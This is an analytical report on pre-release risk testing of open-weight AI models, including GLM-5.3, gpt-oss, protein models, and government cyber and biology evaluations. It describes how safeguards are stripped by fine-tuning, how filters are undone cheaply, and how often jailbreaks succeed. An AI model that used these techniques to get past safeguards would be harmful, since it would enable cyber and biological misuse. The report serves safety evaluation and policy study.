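Tests by outsiders after the release give little sign that the two weeks made misuse much harder. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be welcome. CAISI had published an assessment of the model's cyber ability on 17 September. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios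 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). All these results came out too late to affect the release. By 2 September, people had downloaded one set of compressed copies, made by outsiders to run on smaller machines, more than 74,000 times.

### The terms of release and a smaller model

According to noze, the licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the permissive MIT licence, under which people can use, modify and sell the model, but adds a security condition. A business with revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

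The clause could give Z.ai some influence over how the biggest cloud companies protect the model. As a defence against misuse, it is aimed at the wrong users, because companies of that size generally have security departments, while a small hosting firm or an anonymous person with enough hardware needs no review. The clause may have more to do with commercial bargaining than with stopping hackers, although Z.ai describes it as a security measure.

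Z.ai did not delay GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with about 321 billion parameters to the main model's 753 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the Flash weights, under a plain MIT licence, before those of the main model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times, by noze's count. Flash may be much weaker at hacking, which would justify treating it differently. But the *GLM-5.3* page gives no scores for Flash, so outsiders can't tell from that page whether Z.ai had checked this.

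### What defenders got from the delay

Z.ai argued that open release would help the people who protect software. It presented the model as an alternative to restricted models such as Mythos, which small security teams and volunteer programmers may be unable to get. It also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to the model for defensive work. The argument has some merit. Axios reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping.

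Yicai reported that the teams had begun sending the flaws they found to China's national vulnerability databases so that software makers could repair them. But repairing more than a thousand flaws in operating systems, browsers and network software is likely to take much longer than the two-week head start, and users then have to install the updates. Anthropic also gave defenders early access when it announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues credit those defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, Anthropic can keep access restricted for as long as it likes, while Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

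### Biology dropped out of the account

Z.ai gave cyber security as its only reason for the delay. Li called the evaluation comprehensive, so it may have included biology, but the model page contains no biology results and no test of whether the model refuses dangerous biology questions.

Z.ai had a specific reason to assess GLM-5.3's biological risks. About a month before the launch, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. GLM-5.3 shares GLM-5.2's base model, so it probably has similar biological knowledge. The extra training might have made it more cautious or more useful to someone with bad intentions, but Z.ai has published nothing that shows which.

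Commercial incentives may explain part of the difference. A high cyber score attracts programmers and security firms, but a high score for dangerous biology would attract few customers a company would want. Developers may also find it easier to get outside help with cyber. Security firms have a reason to work with the developer of a model like GLM-5.3 because early access gives them a new tool. A virologist gains much less from finding out whether the model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the work requires more care. Developers may therefore be unable to form the kind of partnership for biology that Z.ai formed for cyber, in which case they would have to pay for the expertise or rely on a government.

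### Drawing conclusions from one release

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 but kept selling access to the model throughout, so the delay postponed free downloads more than income. This is good evidence that a company can hold back weights without giving up its product. Other developers with a hosted service could do the same, but a university laboratory that only publishes weights would have to withhold the whole model.

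The case is poor evidence of how often developers take this kind of care, because reporters covered it partly for being unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that it was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Reporters would have had little reason to cover a developer that quietly tested a model, found nothing alarming and published the weights on schedule.

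Wagner also took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. He may be right, but confirming it would require seeing the evaluation itself. Saying that a model hacks too well for immediate release is also good advertising, and Z.ai was promoting GLM-5.3 as a rival to Mythos. It could have announced the two-week delay out of concern about misuse or to get attention. The motive would be easier to tell if an assessor had put its name to the results or a bad result had pushed the release past its planned date, but Z.ai named no assessor and released the weights on time.

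## Experiments on altered open-weight models

Z.ai published cyber scores for the released version of GLM-5.3, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it. Testing only the released version can understate the risk, because the model's refusals may hide knowledge it already has and further training may give it abilities it lacked at release.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b illustrates the first problem. On a set of long questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had altered scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. A developer that tested only the released model would have published a score of about 0%.

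### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested altered copies of gpt-oss. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported this kind of test before release.

The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made one version that almost never refused requests and two that were as capable as they could make them, one in biology and the other in cyber security. They trained the biology version with a web browser and on specialist questions and laboratory protocols. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag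 challenges and kept a separate professional-level set for the final test.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. Comparing it with the open-weight models showed how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with models they could download.

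| Biology test | What it covers | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers seldom record | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
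| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols, although OpenAI had built extra training data for that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The results were a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own, because on average the altered versions did about as well as o3. The altered versions scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

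In cyber security, the extra training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model also failed on all five simulated computer networks unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

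The cyber result may not carry over to other models. Z.ai's further training made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at building cyberattacks. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but the improvement suggests that developers shouldn't assume further training will add little cyber capability.

### How far the gpt-oss results reassure

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cyber security even after the extra training. The researchers thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

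Wallace and colleagues did not alter the three rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, but it does not establish the absolute level of risk. The researchers acknowledge that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much.

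The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Its training sets were fairly small, its software tools were basic, and it did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

A developer repeating the study now would have less reason to expect a reassuring result. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Being no more capable than o3 was a useful standard that August, but the best open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, have since surpassed o3.

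OpenAI also had METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its method and results. METR (2025) sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The model card lists the recommendations that OpenAI adopted separately from those it did not.

The review covered the reasoning as well as the scores, which is rare even among leading companies. But METR describes its scope as intentionally narrow. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, improve or add to the tests, and be feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. A proposal to run a three-month laboratory trial or to keep the weights private would not have qualified.

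### What a small team could repeat

Most developers without specialist staff could not carry out the full study. For TroubleshootingBench alone, biologists with doctorates contributed more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept about half of them after quality checks. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped build two of the other tests. Wallace and colleagues write that a novice would not have had the expertise to assemble some of the training data.

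The computing could also be expensive. The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, not the cost of the study, but it gives a sense of scale. At $4 an hour for an H100, a high-end AI chip, $1 million buys 250,000 hours, about an eighth of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b.

Some of OpenAI's advantages had nothing to do with money. It could compare gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which outsiders can't obtain, and it had already assigned o3 a risk level. A small developer could compare its model with other open-weight models, but that would show only whether its model was riskier than the others, not whether any of them was safe.

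Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, according to Wallace and colleagues. These were the cheaper parts of the study, so a machine-learning team could learn much of what OpenAI learned by testing a version of its own model that doesn't refuse, with a browser and public question sets. The team would still need a biologist to interpret the scores. This testing might also miss abilities that appear only after specialist training, so a low score would be weaker evidence than one from OpenAI's study.

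### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The research group FAR.AI has published software for the cheaper kind of test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" before and after its safeguards are removed. The toolkit makes altered versions of a model, runs the same tests on them and the original, and reports the difference.

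Ideally, the testers would ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be hazardous. They instead measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to dangerous work. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05). If compliance rises to 95% and accuracy stays the same, the model scores 0.76.

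Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Safety training had made the models refuse harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%.

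Most of the unaltered Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. Once the researchers removed the safeguards, scores rose steadily with size. A developer that tested only the versions it shipped could therefore release increasingly knowledgeable models and report the same low risk in each model card. The Qwen models followed the same pattern, but the researchers caution that two model families are too few to show that it is general.

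Altering a model sometimes damaged it. Some altered versions scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original on harmless trivia questions, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Other versions showed almost no loss. An attacker may therefore be able to alter a model with little or no loss of quality, and a test that used only one kind of alteration could give the wrong impression of the damage.

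The toolkit suits a team of machine-learning engineers because all scoring is automated. The largest models it supports have about 300 billion parameters and need a machine with eight H100s, which costs $32 an hour at $4 per chip per hour. The researchers had to handle the 405-billion-parameter Llama model separately, and the even larger GLM-5.3 would also need further engineering.

The toolkit doesn't replace a specialist. A language model wrote its 1,111 harmful requests, and another model removed any that seemed safe. That is adequate for measuring refusals, but the requests aren't a biologist's list of what an attacker would need to know. The toolkit's formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate the model's ability. But the toolkit doesn't train the model to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did, so it could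 understate what a determined attacker would get from the model. The toolkit also sets no threshold for release.

Casper and colleagues add that no toolkit yet covers the full range of ways to alter a model, and that results can depend heavily on the settings testers choose. There is no standard procedure, so two developers could both report a tampering evaluation after doing very different amounts of work. Government testers have not made up for this. CAISI, for example, chose not to test altered weights.

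### Removing dangerous material before training

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might prefer a model that never learned the dangerous material. Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology text and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker in biology.

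A stricter filter did better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still did poorly on questions related to biological threats after as many as 10,000 steps of further training intended to undo the filter. UK AISI, which took part in the research, says that filtering can resist this kind of retraining more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add later. But Casper and colleagues note that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example by pasting in a scientific paper. Retraining for 10,000 steps is also cheap, at about $50 for a single run by a later estimate from UK AISI and its partners.

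Filtering matters even more for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns the patterns in millions of these strings, and scientists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models cannot detect a user's intent and so cannot refuse a request. Their developers have to rely on other protections, such as choosing the training data or restricting access.

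Two well-known developers filtered their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of the protein model ESM3 left out a large set of viral proteins when training its open-weight version. According to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

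### UK AISI's test of filtered protein models

Earlier researchers had shown that further training on the viruses excluded from Evo 2's training data could improve some of the model's risky abilities. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much of that they had restored. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team from UK AISI, SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere, trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch to compare them.

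The models used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The tests measured how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch.

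Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at predicting mutations in those proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. The largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher on this task than the smallest, on a correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Among filtered models, the gain was only 0.071, or 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained about 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. A developer could therefore weaken a model's performance on viral proteins with little effect on most of its legitimate users.

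Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had handled best. In the largest model, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse. A developer that filtered its data and checked only the average could easily think it had protected against viruses for which filtering had hardly changed the model's predictions.

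The protection was also cheap to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins, the models recovered almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. That figure excludes finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. It also excludes the skill required, which may be less of an obstacle than it was. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models.

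Maiwald and colleagues found that reversing the effects of filtering took more resources in larger models, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the largest model in the study. But the study tested only one design, trained each model only once, and did not look for ways around the filter that need fewer resources. Most importantly, the tests measure how well a model predicts features of viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to a person's ability to cause harm.

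The researchers suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. Restricting a model may not be enough if others can rebuild it. UK AISI and SecureBio developed a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such models from limited public information, described in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

### How rarely biological developers document safeguards

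Most biological models have no documented safeguard. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models.

| Practice | Share of all 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Test of a risky ability before release | 2.3% |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% |

Leading language models account for 60% of the risk assessments and 68% of the tests. About 12 other models have a risk assessment, and about 9 have a test. Of the other models, 1.4% have a safeguard, compared with 95% of the leading language models. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which describes an earlier dataset, also reported that fewer than 3% of models had any safeguard.

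Many of the models do things like search for drug molecules, and some may pose so little risk that a safeguard would be pointless, so these figures don't mean that 97% of developers were negligent. The true share of models with safeguards may also be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the language model found, but for most of the models in the data they did not check for any it had missed. Epoch AI found downloadable weights for only about 23% of the models, although UK AISI describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight.

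Universities produce most of these models. Their developers often know far more biology than a company like Z.ai is known to, but understanding proteins doesn't mean knowing how someone might misuse a protein model. Some teams judge the risk themselves on a conference checklist, where they state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data. They can answer "N/A" if they believe their work poses no such risk.

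*Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) gives that answer on the grounds that its model analyses gene activity in cells and does not design biological sequences. That reason is sensible, and a specialist might well agree with it. The same answer is harder to accept in *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026), which presents a method for designing biological molecules. The paper says that the team is not releasing a new model, but also that any code it releases will carry a warning that the designs need expert review and biosafety screening before experimental use, so the risk is not obviously zero. Neither paper's explanation mentions advice from a biosecurity specialist. Two papers can't show how common this is, but they show that a team can complete the form without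 consulting one.

Evo 2 is one of the exceptions, as Epoch AI credits its developers with both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous abilities before release. It is less clear how they got their biosecurity advice, because Epoch AI counts both consulting biosecurity experts and a developer's own written analysis as risk assessments. A smaller team could copy Evo 2's filter without an adviser, since public databases record which viruses infect which kinds of organism. The team would still need someone to judge whether the filter covered its own model's dangerous uses, and whether a safeguard that others might reverse for less than $100 was enough to justify publishing the weights.

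## Government tests of open-weight models

A developer with nobody to make these judgements might hope that CAISI or UK AISI will make them instead. Both government bodies have specialist staff and have published tests of well-known open-weight models. These tests are a good guide to what the models can do in cyber security, but they contain very little on biology, and most appeared after people could already download the weights.

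### Five tests in ten months

CAISI published four tests by itself and a fifth with UK AISI.

| Model | When the results came out | Cyber ability | Refusals | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 and about six weeks after V3.1 | Yes | Yes | General science only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025, 36 days after release | Yes | No | General science only |
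| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026, within about a month of release | Yes | No | General science only |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026, 31 days after release | Yes | Yes | General science, and refusals of sensitive questions |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of the weights | Yes | Briefly | None |

None of the institutes reports any help from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. CAISI didn't need help, because the models' weights were already public. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in 2025 CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies rather than through the company's own service. CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. A developer can therefore get a government test without paying or even asking for it, but has no say in what the institute measures or when the results appear.

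All five tests are of Chinese models because a White House plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in two of them, but only as a comparison. The announcement of the 2025 results quoted US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the test also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, and UK AISI's own tests of GLM-5.2 later gave a similar result to CAISI's. This is some evidence that CAISI doesn't choose tests to make Chinese models look weak, which a reader might reasonably suspect given its mandate.

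The 2025 test was the broadest, with 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The models differed most in their safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to the law and policy site Just Security. These safeguard results are more useful to a company choosing a chatbot than to someone assessing the danger of the weights, because a malicious user could remove the refusals from any of the open-weight models.

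CAISI ran two cyber tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, and it outscored gpt-oss on only one. On CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real software, Kimi scored 50.5% and gpt-oss scored 42.2%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Kimi scored 40.0% and gpt-oss scored 49.5%. Depending on the test, a developer that ran only one could have concluded either that its model was the most capable open-weight model in the group at hacking or that it added no new capability. CAISI also measured political censorship in four languages, but not whether the model refused dangerous requests.

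### How CAISI calculates a lag

The main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that it trailed the best American models by about eight months. To get that figure, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's ability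 was close to GPT-5's, which had come out about eight months earlier.

The method combines many tests into one number, which depends on the tests chosen. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the eight-month figure does not measure cyber ability specifically. CAISI ran only one new cyber test on V4 Pro and estimated the model's score of 32% from a subset of the tasks.

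V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. Developers have a commercial reason to choose tests on which their models do well. This is bad for buyers but may do less harm to a risk assessment, because exaggerating a model's ability makes it look more dangerous. A dangerous ability that nobody tested is a greater worry.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

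GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. This assessment comes closest of the five tests to a domain risk assessment because it covered both the model's capabilities and its refusals.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to customers. To check that the model was running correctly, it reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results. It added no outside filters, so the model had the same protections as it would for a person running it at home. CAISI measured the full ability of the closed American models with their outside filters switched off, then switched the filters on for its refusal tests.

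ExploitBench was the harder of the two cyber tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. The patch reveals roughly where the flaw is, so the model doesn't have to find it. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can.

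In the benchmark, a model can capture up to 16 flags for each attack. The first flags are for reaching the flawed code and making the program crash. Later ones require the model to read and write the program's memory at will, and then to take control of what the program does. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of all available flags that the model captures.

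| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, GLM-5.2 captured between three and four per flaw on average, and Mythos Preview about nine. Most of GLM-5.2's flags probably came from the early stages of the attacks, since Kimi K3 later scored higher without once achieving arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2's score doesn't mean that it completed a fifth of the attacks.

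GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks. A developer that ran only the first test could have reported strong cyber safeguards. The results probably differed because only the malicious requests stated a criminal purpose, which a criminal can leave out. This is hard for a developer to fix because defenders build attacks too, and their requests may look exactly the same.

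In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI measured detail by counting how many of each question's expected keywords appeared in the answer, and it did not score accuracy. Public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed, which suggests that a model can comply with a jailbreak and still give a poor answer.

In the assessment's general science results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. The GPQA gap is small partly because both models are near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. Still, a model far behind in hacking may not be equally far behind in biology.

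CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. This probably made little difference for exploit development, because the model had not refused any of those tasks. It matters more in biology, where refusals may have hidden what the model knew. The assessment also couldn't show how much the model would gain from further training, which added a great deal in GLM-5.3's case.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

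UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 when it was available only as a hosted service, so they could not download it as CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. They ran only a limited set of cyber tests, citing the model's "hosting setup".

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

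The joint test put GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had given it 21.4% in its own report six days earlier, and Z.ai later published the same 24.4%. The institutes don't explain the change, which may come from running the benchmark differently. The three-point difference doesn't affect the ranking, but it is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

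The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. This one, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps in order. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
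|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The complete attack shows that Kimi K3 can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help once it has a way in. How reliably it can do so is unclear, because with one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anything from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry without being noticed. The exercise was easier than a real attack in some respects, since the network had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route open.

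### Whether the Kimi K3 results could have changed the release

Moonshot had four days between the results and the planned release of the weights. That was enough time to postpone the release but not to retrain the model's refusals and test them again, and people could have removed the new refusals after downloading the weights anyway. In practice, Moonshot could choose to publish the weights on schedule, later or not at all.

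The results gave Moonshot reasons both to release Kimi K3 and to hold it back. The institutes' main finding was that the model performed "significantly below" the best closed models, which a company could easily take as permission to release it. But they also found that it beat GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks, getting six steps further into the simulated network on average and completing the attack once. Kimi K3 therefore added something to what people could already download, which was the standard OpenAI had considered before releasing gpt-oss. The institutes set no level of ability at which they would have advised against release, so nobody could say whether the model had passed or failed.

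Moonshot released the weights and a technical report afterwards, according to the technology news site TechInformed. The company may have seen the results before the public did, but there is no public evidence that the results changed the release.

The test would have been more useful to Moonshot if it had come earlier or covered more. UK AISI said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 more fully after the weights were released. AISI's list of publications showed no such test by 25 November, four months after the planned release date. AISI may have tested the model without publishing the results.

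### The argument that a trailing model needs no assessment

Most open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, which suggests that testers could save scarce specialists' time by skipping some of them. Suppose a new open-weight model is about as capable as a closed model that has been on sale for six months. The closed model's developer assessed it carefully before releasing it, and no catastrophe followed. On this argument, testers would learn nothing new from assessing the open-weight model.

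The first step is to establish that the open-weight model trails closed ones. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The seven-month estimate comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

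Other estimates are similar, although they measure different things. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index from Epoch AI to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, about half of CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open with closed, and the two use different benchmarks. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Because the lag varies between models, a developer can't rely on a typical figure to predict its own model's lag.

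Even if a model does trail, the argument leaves out the difference in safeguards. The closed model's developer judged it acceptable with monitoring, filters and account bans in place. An equally capable open-weight model has none of these once people run it themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes the same point about GLM-5.2. To find out what American models could do, the institutes had to use versions with those protections switched off, which an ordinary criminal with a paid account doesn't get. UK AISI, by contrast, met few refusals from the open-weight models, and got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional ones by asking again.

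Defenders can also use the lag to estimate how long they have before a capability spreads. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November, though UK AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, and Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two scores come from different set-ups, and Barry's broader index suggests a longer lag. But on this one benchmark, an open-weight model seems to have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

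A model can do damage even if it is less capable than the best ones. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on repairs to the Firefox browser that were already public in the source code but had not yet reached users in an update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the repair can exploit it until the update arrives. Closed models were better, but GLM-5.3 still built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. AsiaOne reported that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 gave the strongest performance the firm had recorded from an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

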